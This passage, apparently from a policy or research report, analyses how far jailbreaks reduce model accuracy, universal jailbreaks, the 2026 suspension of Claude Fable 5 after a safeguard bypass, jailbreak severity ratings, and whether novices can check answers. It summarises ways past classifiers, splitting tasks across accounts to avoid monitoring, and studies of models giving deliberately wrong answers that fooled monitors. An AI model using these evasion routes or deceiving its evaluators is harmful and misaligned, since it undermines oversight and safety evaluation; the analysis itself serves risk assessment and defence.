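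The CloningScenarios results also show why the tax alone can mislead. Letting Opus 4.6 reason for longer raised its normal accuracy from 75.8% to 97.0% and its jailbroken accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the tax rose even though the jailbroken answers improved. The accuracy of those answers is what matters to an attacker, and on all five benchmarks Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak beat Sonnet 4.5, a midrange model, without one.

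A small jailbreak tax (the relative drop in accuracy) can still mean many more errors. On GPQA Diamond, the tax on Opus 4.6 was only 5.5%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 7.6% to 12.7%. A user who can't spot mistakes would act on about two thirds more wrong answers.

### Which questions and which jailbreaks cost the most

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that required reasoning than on those that only required recalling a fact. The Anthropic team measured how much reasoning a benchmark needed by comparing each model's accuracy when it had to answer at once with its best accuracy when it could reason first. Reasoning added 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and only one on WMDP Bio, and the average tax was nearly twice as high on GPQA Diamond. The pattern isn't exact, because reasoning helped less on CloningScenarios than on GPQA Diamond, yet the tax was higher on CloningScenarios.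 The researchers call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

Longer jailbreaks also reduced accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of text a jailbreak added and the accuracy lost. The correlation held separately for the coded jailbreaks and the others. Many of the longest ones hide the question in an elaborate code, and a model that misreads the question can't answer it. In transcripts from three of the models, the researchers found that accuracy closely followed success at deciphering. Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, which explains much of the difference between strong and weak models.

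The strongest automated attack cost almost no accuracy.

Deciphering may also explain why the two studies disagree about model size. The Anthropic team's jailbreaks used fixed templates, so a capable model could still recover the original question. Several of the attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested used another model to rewrite or translate the question, which can lose information that even a very capable model can't restore. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different models. But a shared prompt is a fixed template, so the Anthropic results are the better guide to what a novice would copy.

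### What a novice would lose

A novice's loss would probably be larger than the 7.7% average for Opus 4.6, partly because the researchers tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best score for each jailbreak and benchmark. They could pick the best score because they had the correct answers, which a person with a real question doesn't have. No single way of asking was best in more than about a fifth of cases, and sticking to one typically lowered the score by several percentage points. A novice who always asks in the same way would therefore get somewhat worse answers than the study reports, though still far better than the worst results from 2025.

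The average also covers jailbreaks that a novice couldn't use. Most of the 28 don't get past the classifiers that Anthropic now runs, and the study measured their effect on accuracy separately from whether they did. In a test with 25 harmful biology questions, some complicated codes evaded the classifier between 52% and 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. A novice on a well-defended hosted model can use only jailbreaks that get past the classifiers, and several of those reduce accuracy much more than the average. On a model without classifiers, a short and simple prompt may be enough, and the loss of accuracy would then be small.

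The multiple-choice format also hides part of the loss, because a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the model's advantage over guessing falls from 55 points to 35, a loss of 36% instead of 25%. Half of the ten ways of asking also presented the possible answers in plain text at the end, even when the jailbreak had encoded the question, whereas an attacker doesn't have a list of options that includes the right one.

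All the questions were harmless, and the researchers assumed that the losses would carry over to harmful ones. They tested only their own company's models but expect the trend to hold for others. They also tried a few jailbreaks on a model working as an agent. The average loss there was larger, at 40%, but they treat that result as preliminary.

The Anthropic team concluded from these results that safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a system is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Developers should assume that a jailbroken model gives its full uplift unless they have tested that particular model, jailbreak and task. Most of the limitations suggest that a typical novice loses more than 7.7%, but a safety case has to hold against the best prompt in circulation, and some jailbreaks barely reduce capability. The tax has also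 been shrinking as models improve, so a developer who relied on it would have to remeasure it with every release.

### What the model knew to begin with

The tax compares a jailbroken model with the same model's normal performance, which may be poor on the subject that the attacker cares about. Rearranging the formula makes this clear:

jailbroken accuracy = baseline accuracy × (1 − tax)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time about ordinary chemistry and 40% of the time about a closely guarded process. If a jailbreak tax of 10% lowers each rate by a tenth, a user gets correct answers 81% of the time on the first subject and 36% on the second. The second figure is low mainly because the model was right only 40% of the time without the jailbreak.

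In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbroken answers often contain invented content. Developers don't deliberately train models on good criminal manuals, and the training data about crime is often fragmentary, outdated or false. When a jailbreak forces an answer, the model fills the gaps with made-up material in a sinister tone. Researchers typically use another model to judge whether the jailbreak worked, but Yan and colleagues found that these verdicts depend more on tone than on factual accuracy, so the judge can rate a fictional procedure as dangerous.

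To measure what models know, the team used manuals and underground forums to write questions about drugs, explosives, firearms and financial fraud, then tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On open questions, the models' answers contained only 17% to 28% of the key terms in the reference answer. On true-or-false questions, the models were right 62% to 67% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They did better relative to guessing on multiple choice, where they got 41% to 62% right. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer three times with the options in a different order, which a guesser would manage less than 2% of the time.

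The multiple-choice scores suggest that the models know much more than the argument about invention implies. Counting key terms also penalizes correct answers that describe another method or use other words. An underground manual may also be wrong. All four models date from 2024. Yan and colleagues tested knowledge without jailbreaks, so their results are a reason to expect invented content in jailbroken answers but don't measure how much there is.

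Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, checked whether 245 multi-step answers that four public collections had labeled as successful jailbreaks were correct. They had a model split each answer into steps, search the web for evidence on each step, and check that the steps came in a workable order. The checker rejected 58 answers (24%), mostly because of false claims or faulty procedures. The share rejected ranged from none of 77 answers in one collection to 26 of 51 in another.

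About three quarters of the answers therefore passed, so invented content seems to spoil a sizable minority of jailbroken answers. The samples are small, though, and the checker makes mistakes. It also checks mainly for errors in what an answer contains, so vague instructions can pass even when they leave out details the user would need.

### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Some models deliberately give false answers to harmful requests. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models whose answers sound harmful but contain subtle errors that make them useless. More capable models did this more convincingly. The answers fooled every tested monitor that judged jailbreaks by the model's output.

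Wu and colleagues used 154 such answers to test their own checker, which accepted 42% of them as successful jailbreaks. Five other judging methods accepted between 57% and 96%. Nobody had confirmed that each answer was wrong, only that the model had chosen to be dishonest, so some of the accepted answers may have been correct. Even so, the result suggests that the checker also missed many errors in the public collections, where the true share of invalid answers could be higher than 24%.

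A deliberately wrong answer could stop a novice more effectively than a refusal, since someone who gets a refusal knows to look for another prompt. But developers can't rely on this, because the tendency to give such answers varied unpredictably even between models from the same family, and the researchers found no apparent cause. They could reliably detect the dishonesty by examining a model's internal calculations, which the owner of an open-weight copy can see but users of a hosted model can't.

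## Whether one prompt covers a whole task

Anyone who wants to break into a company's network or make a toxic chemical needs answers to many questions. A shared prompt that gets a model to answer the first question may fail on the fifth if the fifth is about a subject the developer guards more closely. Even if the model answers every question, a small error in one of twenty steps may be enough to ruin the task.

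### How much a prompt unlocks

Clymer and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to work on any question. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, used a less strict definition in its announcement *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons.

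A jailbreak can meet FAR.AI's definition and still leave a task unfinished. If a task needs five kinds of forbidden help and a prompt has an independent 75% chance of unlocking each, the prompt has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of unlocking all five. A narrow prompt with a 20% chance of unlocking each would unlock all five about three times in 10,000.

Both figures are probably too low for a real attacker. The requests in one task tend to resemble each other, so a prompt that unlocks the first is more likely to unlock the rest. An attacker can also get missing parts from a second prompt, another chatbot or a textbook, so the prompt only has to unlock what the attacker can't get elsewhere. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks the hardest part could help more than a broad one that doesn't.

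Universal jailbreaks are much harder to find for some models than for others. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at a cost of roughly $58 each, and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,200.

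Finding no working attack among 1,000 random ones implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work. But a skilled attacker doesn't choose at random, and FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum that any leading model should pass. Universal jailbreaks of well-defended models exist. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that one automated attack got past Anthropic's classifiers on three earlier Claude models for 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology questions. Building such an attack takes expertise, but the diffusion argument requires only one expert willing to publish it.

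### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much one jailbreak unlocked, and the dispute took a leading model off the market for more than two weeks.

On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure, through Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), its safeguards were meant to prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that this happened in fewer than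 5% of sessions on average, and that over 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their method led Fable 5 to identify a number of software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of Amazon's report, and on June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on both models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

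Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known weaknesses. Other public models could find the same weaknesses without a jailbreak. The company also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones, because every safeguard in use has this kind of gap.

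Later tests gave Anthropic more support. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the weaknesses Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. If those results are right, Amazon's jailbreak gave a novice no advantage over using an ordinary chatbot.

According to Anthropic, a jailbreak can succeed without unlocking anything dangerous. A classifier makes mistakes near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, so the company sets it to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside the margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin to one specific dangerous behavior. Anthropic classified every jailbreak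 of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

### What the government had reason to fear

The government published much less of its reasoning. According to Anthropic, the letter announcing the order cited national security but gave no specific details. In *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение relayed a Politico report that officials considered the weakness critical and first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the export controls followed.

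The officials had grounds for concern even if Amazon's example was harmless. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the public from using that ability, and outsiders found a gap in them within three days of release. Finding a gap that gives access to routine work might be a first step toward finding one that gives access to more of the model's abilities.

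It is also hard to show that a jailbreak is narrow. Amazon's report established some things that the jailbreak could do, but Anthropic needed to establish its limits. Easy examples are poor evidence of those limits, because solving a problem that weak models can also solve doesn't show whether the jailbreak would unlock the harder problems that only Fable 5 can solve. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's claim that the model's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. That lead would be smallest on short tasks such as finding a few simple weaknesses.

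Testing that finds no universal jailbreak also guarantees little once a model is public. Anthropic said that its staff, outside organizations and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour looking for a jailbreak, they would add 10,000 hours. Most would be less skilled than the professional testers, but they would try a greater variety of approaches.

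Still, the order was a blunt response to the public evidence. It took the model away from every user, including people using it to find and repair weaknesses, because of a demonstration that cheaper models could also reproduce. Most of the evidence about those models comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, though the government's decision to lift the controls gives that evidence some indirect support.

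The two sides settled the dispute after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

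The 99% figure applies to one technique. It doesn't measure how the classifier handles variations people might develop once the original stops working, and the history of DAN suggests they will try.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

According to Politico, both sides agreed that the government had no clear tools for assessing such incidents. Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Anthropic published after Fable 5's return covers only hacking and has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

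Four scores determine the level:

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker well beyond the tools already available |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

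The first two scores measure what an attacker gets, and the other two measure how soon that could become a practical problem. A shared prompt would, by definition, get the highest discoverability score. According to the draft, breadth matters more when an attack has several steps, because a broad technique is more likely to cover them all.

Assessors score capability gain first, and a zero ends the assessment. By that rule, Amazon's jailbreak would probably rate 0 overall if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. The scale that Anthropic helped write therefore supports its side of the dispute, though the rule is sensible and matches how researchers define uplift. The draft lets assessors raise a rating above the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it when a narrow jailbreak reveals one very serious weakness, or when several jailbreaks combine into something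 worse.

The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have rated highly, since the example assumes that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

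In that example the rating falls because defenders have caught up. It can also fall because a rival company releases a model that gives the same dangerous help without any jailbreak. The capability gain then drops to zero, even though nobody is safer. Developers can use such a rating to decide which jailbreak to repair first, but it is a poor guide to the total danger from all available models.

The Frontier Model Forum has since taken up the idea. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework has almost the same four scores, each from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack. In November 2026, when the industry had not yet adopted a standard, Tom's Hardware reported that the Forum was accepting comments on version 1.0 until December 21 and advised against relying on it before then.

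Neither draft covers biological or chemical weapons, and neither does the program through which researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the program for accepting reports from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, but calls for an equivalent program that covers these weapons.

### How errors add up over many steps

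Even if a prompt unlocks every request that a task needs, the model still has to give usable help at every step. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a model that looks highly reliable on single questions would fail most such tasks.

That calculation assumes that the first mistake ends the attempt. If the attacker can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, the step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing all 20 steps then rises to 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%, which is roughly the chance of completing a single step without a retry.

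The retry helps only if the attacker notices the failure. The last column of this table shows the results if the attacker notices half of the failed steps and carries on after the others, even though the task has already gone wrong.

| Steps | No retries | One retry, all failures noticed | One retry, half of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99% | 88% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 59% |
| 50 | 8% | 88% | 26% |

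Retries also change the result of the illustration in *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which classifiers cut the chance of finishing 50 steps from about 8% to two in a million. With one checked retry per step, the chance of finishing is about 88% without classifiers and 7% with them, so the classifiers cut the attacker's chances by a factor of about 13 instead of tens of thousands.

Real errors aren't independent, either. A model tends to get most steps right in some subjects and make several mistakes in others. If a model gets every step right on half of all tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half, its average success rate per step is 95%. It completes 56% of 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if every step in every task had a 95% chance of success, because its errors are concentrated in tasks it would probably fail anyway.

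The same correlation makes retries less useful. A second attempt may well succeed if the step failed because of an unlucky choice of words, but it will probably repeat the mistake if the cause was a gap in the model's knowledge. If half of all failures come from such gaps, one retry can raise the success rate per step from 95% to at most 97.5%, and the chance of completing 20 steps to at most about 60%.

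Some mistakes also do more harm than forcing a second attempt. An attacker can rerun a crashed program a minute later, but an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access for good, and a ruined batch of material may be expensive or risky to replace. The simple product is most accurate when failures are hidden or permanent, and much too pessimistic when they are obvious and easy to repair.

### What happens when the model does the work itself

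The calculations so far don't depend on who checks each step. An agent is a model connected to tools that carries out many steps by itself and receives their results. It can run the code it has written, read the error message and correct the mistake, so the user doesn't have to notice the failure. This removes some of the difficulty of a long task for a novice, provided the tools' results show whether each step worked.

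A jailbreak might interfere with that ability. The jailbreak tax on exam questions is small for the strongest models, but an agent has to follow its original instructions through a long series of actions, which the jailbreak may disrupt. The preliminary agent experiment in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, mentioned in the previous section, used a variant of Claude Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so any loss had to come from the jailbreak. The agent worked on open-ended biology research tasks. It could use tools and hand parts of the work to other copies of the model, and it then had to combine the results into a final answer.

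Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. The team tried nine jailbreaks on 30 tasks each, which lowered the agent's score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The same variant had lost only 8% to 15% on single questions. The researchers suspect that small reasoning errors compound over a long task, but didn't test this.

The jailbreaks varied widely around this average. The most damaging reduced the agent's score by 75.6% and the least damaging by 1.7%. An attacker who knew this would choose one that did little damage, if it also got past the safeguards, so the average is a poor guide to the best available attack. It is a better guide to how a novice would fare by copying whichever prompt is at hand, not knowing that another would work better.

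The researchers had to adapt jailbreaks written for single questions to a long task, and a more skilled attacker might adapt them better. The strongest automated attack barely affected answers to single questions but impaired the agent far more on the long task. The researchers attribute this to how the attack interfered with the agent's instructions, and they expect that a determined attacker could fix the problem. However, the agents often failed to keep their activity disguised, so a monitor would probably have caught many of the attempts the experiment counted.

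Both problems matter for the diffusion argument because a prompt that works well in a chat window may need skilled changes before it works for an agent, and a person who only copies text can't make those changes. But someone else could make them once and publish the new version, as happened with successive versions of DAN.

An earlier study, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller loss of competence. It gave agents harmful tasks that required several uses of simulated tools. One jailbreak, adapted slightly for agents, made leading models of the time comply with many of the tasks, and the models remained nearly as competent as they were without it. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. *AgentHarm* concentrated on a single plain-language jailbreak, and one of the nine jailbreaks in the 2026 experiment also barely reduced competence. In addition, the tasks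 in *AgentHarm* were short by current standards, so errors had less chance to accumulate.

### How fast long tasks have become feasible

Even a large loss may not protect anyone for long if the model's normal performance is improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May it reported 6 of 10.

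If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing 30% of the runs would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and completing 60% would require 98.4%. The completion rate doubles when the failure rate per step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%. A developer who tests a model only on single steps could easily overlook such a small change. A modest improvement in a model can therefore turn a long task it usually fails into one it usually completes.

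Ten runs are too few to measure the pace precisely. If the model's true success rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a rise this large more than one time in ten. The stronger evidence is that a model repeatedly completed all 32 steps.

The conditions of the test favored the attacker. The institute gave the model access to the simulated network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model was also tested without a jailbreak, which might have reduced its ability. If a jailbreak reduced the number of completed runs by 40%, a model that normally finishes 6 of 10 would finish between 3 and 4, about as many as the model finished without a jailbreak in April. This is only an illustration, because the 40% comes from a different model and from biology tasks, but it shows how a month or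 two of progress could make up for a large jailbreak tax.

### Why a long session is easier to catch

A long task on a hosted model also gives the developer more chances to intervene. The risk of a blocked request, like the risk of a ban, grows with every question. If a classifier catches 10% of requests that use a particular jailbreak, a user who makes 20 independent requests has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. Retries help the user complete the task, but each is another request that the classifier can flag.

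As with errors, the assumption of independence is too simple. If a user pastes the same wording around every question, the classifier may miss all 20 requests for the same reason it missed the first. Other safeguards then matter more, because they look for different signs. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of data from Fable 5, which it says lets it investigate jailbreaks and limit the damage. Questions that each look innocent may reveal a plan when someone reads them together, and the developer can then close the account before the user has finished.

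A flagged request can slow the attacker down even if the session continues. On Fable 5, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The attacker loses little if the weaker model is good enough for that step, but if the step needs an ability that only Fable 5 has, the attacker has to find another wording, which creates more suspicious requests.

Long conversations can also weaken a safeguard. A user may start with harmless questions and gradually change the context until the model gives an answer that it would have refused at the start. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests can miss this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that tests by the security company Gray Swan showed that safeguards against chemical and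 biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A longer session is more likely to attract attention, but the model may also become more willing to help. Whether the developer gains overall depends on how quickly it reacts to the first warning.

An attacker can reduce the risk by dividing a task among several accounts or companies, so that no developer sees enough of it to recognize the purpose. This takes some planning and requires knowing which parts look suspicious and how to fit the answers together. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't need to divide the task, because nobody monitors the session. They can also retry a failed step as often as the hardware allows.

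## Whether a novice can tell a correct answer from a wrong one

Retrying a failed step only helps someone who knows that it failed, and a copied prompt doesn't provide that knowledge. The model and the prompt affect whether an answer is correct, but users can recognize a correct answer only from what they already know or can find out. An expert can often reject bad instructions on sight because they contradict long experience. A novice lacks that experience, and the wording offers few clues. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that invented content often has the same tone and fluency as correct content.

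### Ten answers and one choice

Imagine a model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others. If a user asks ten times, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 0.97

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) defines coverage as the chance that at least one answer in a set is correct. If each answer independently has a 30% chance of being correct, coverage for ten answers is 97%, so a user who can recognize a correct answer succeeds 97% of the time. A user who can't, and picks one at random, is right 30% of the time, the same as if they had asked once. Asking 100 times would raise coverage to almost 100%, but this user would still be right only 30% of the time.

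Researchers who try to improve models by generating many answers also have trouble picking out the correct ones. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer eventually passed 95% as the number of answers grew, but the usual methods of choosing among them stopped improving before there were 100 answers per problem. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that choosing reliably requires an additional signal, such as a test or a reviewer who knows the subject.

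The 97% figure is too high because mistakes cluster here, as they do in long tasks. If the model is right 60% of the time on half of all questions and never right on the other half, its average is still 30%, but ten attempts produce at least one correct answer for only about half of the questions.

How much a novice needs to be able to recognize a correct answer depends on how often the model is wrong. If 90% of its answers are right, a novice who picks one at random will be right 90% of the time. The novice then needs little judgment except on long tasks, where small error rates add up. Better models therefore weaken this barrier even if their users don't become more skilled.

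### What a novice can use instead of expertise

Without expertise, the most direct way to check an answer is to follow it and see what happens. This works well where a sound test exists. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the examples of computer code, which a user can run against a set of tests, and mathematical proofs, which a program can check. A faulty program may still pass every test in a limited set. Most fields have no such test, and trying an answer may take too long or cost too much, so the novice needs some way to judge it beforehand.

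A novice who can't judge an answer directly can ask the same question repeatedly and trust the most common answer. This works if the wrong answers differ from each other. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over seven different mistakes, the correct answer will almost certainly be the most common of 100. But if half of all answers contain the same plausible mistake, that mistake will usually be the most common answer. Repetition then makes the user more confident but less likely to be right, because the chance that the correct answer appears more often than the mistake falls from 30% with one answer to about 18% with ten and about 1% with 100.

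Separately trained models often make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers is a less reliable check than it would be if their mistakes were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, which is lower than the 90.5% scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

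The researchers conclude that a majority vote doesn't help, which is too pessimistic for a novice who doesn't know which model is best. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. A unanimous answer was correct at least 95% of the time, since all the models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only five. However, the models were unanimous on at most 100 of the 305 questions, which left the novice with conflicting answers to the rest.

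*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often agree when they are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than a novice might think. The problem may be worse for closely guarded subjects, if the models learned from the same few unreliable texts, but neither study tested this.

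A novice might also favor the answer that seems to address the question most directly. When Manrique and colleagues scored written answers, models that addressed the question more directly tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46). Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones, and some didn't exist.

Another option is to ask the model to check its own answer. Suppose the check approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones (both figures are invented). Out of 100 answers, 30 of them correct, it approves 24 correct ones and 28 wrong ones. An approved answer is then correct 24 / (24 + 28) = 46% of the time, which is better than 30% but still slightly under half. Repeating the check helps less than it seems to, because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes, repeated checks of one answer aren't independent, and a vote among them amplifies whichever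 result is more common.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested several methods for picking the correct answer from a set, including asking for a yes-or-no verdict and combining several checkers. The sets often contained the correct answer, but none of these methods consistently found it. The most repeatable improvements came from training a checker on the same kind of problem and from using a stronger model to produce the answers, and of these a novice can realistically only use a stronger model.

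A model's explanation can make a novice's judgment worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Those who saw relevant passages from the source document judged the answers about as well as those who had the whole document, and did so faster. Those who saw a model's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

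References can mislead even trained people. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) looked at cases in which a physician was right and the model was wrong. When physicians thought the model's cited sources didn't support its answer, they resisted the wrong advice 92% of the time. When they thought at least one source supported it, they resisted only 35% of the time. The citations may not have caused this difference, because a physician who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously.

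### A study in which novices gained a lot

These results suggest that novices should gain little from models in a difficult field. The strongest contrary evidence comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The team, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments for tasks done entirely on a computer ("in silico").

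Ten participants, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between two conditions from task to task. In one, they could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the other, they could use only the internet, with AI search summaries turned off. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer coding tasks, and each typically did one task in one condition. The eight task sets were:

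| Task set | Content | Tasks | Time allowed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology procedures | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills such as interpreting literature and data | 28 | 1.5 hours |
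| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Coding, including work with simulated laboratory equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One design task in several stages | 1 | 13 hours |

The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, which is still a large gain but closer to three and a half times.

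Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. They averaged 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for novices without models, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 10.4%. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had received the most important paper for that task, which probably left the models less to add.

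Experts had answered questions from four of the sets without AI, and the novices with models beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30. But the extra time can't explain the gain from the models, since the novices with only the internet had just as much.

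The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. The best model scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, almost twice the novices' score, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, where novices with models scored 42.2%. Novices could have improved their results on both by copying that model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, above the best model's 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from that set online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

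The study doesn't show that novices could recognize correct answers. Participants who used models and reported 100% confidence were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. Most model users tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. They did better mainly because the models were right far more often than the novices were. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The novices lost part of the benefit through poor judgment, but they still got much more from the models than they could find by searching.

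Even at 17% accuracy, more than four answers in five were wrong. The scoring was strict on three of the sets, where participants had to pick every correct statement from a list and no wrong ones, but the list also gave them help that an attacker wouldn't have. Only ten people answered all the written questions, and some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) notes that in a trial involving physical laboratory work, access to models did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the whole procedure.

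### How many participants had trouble with safeguards

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered this kind of use. If they are right, the participants had little need for a shared prompt, because the models answered most of these questions without one.

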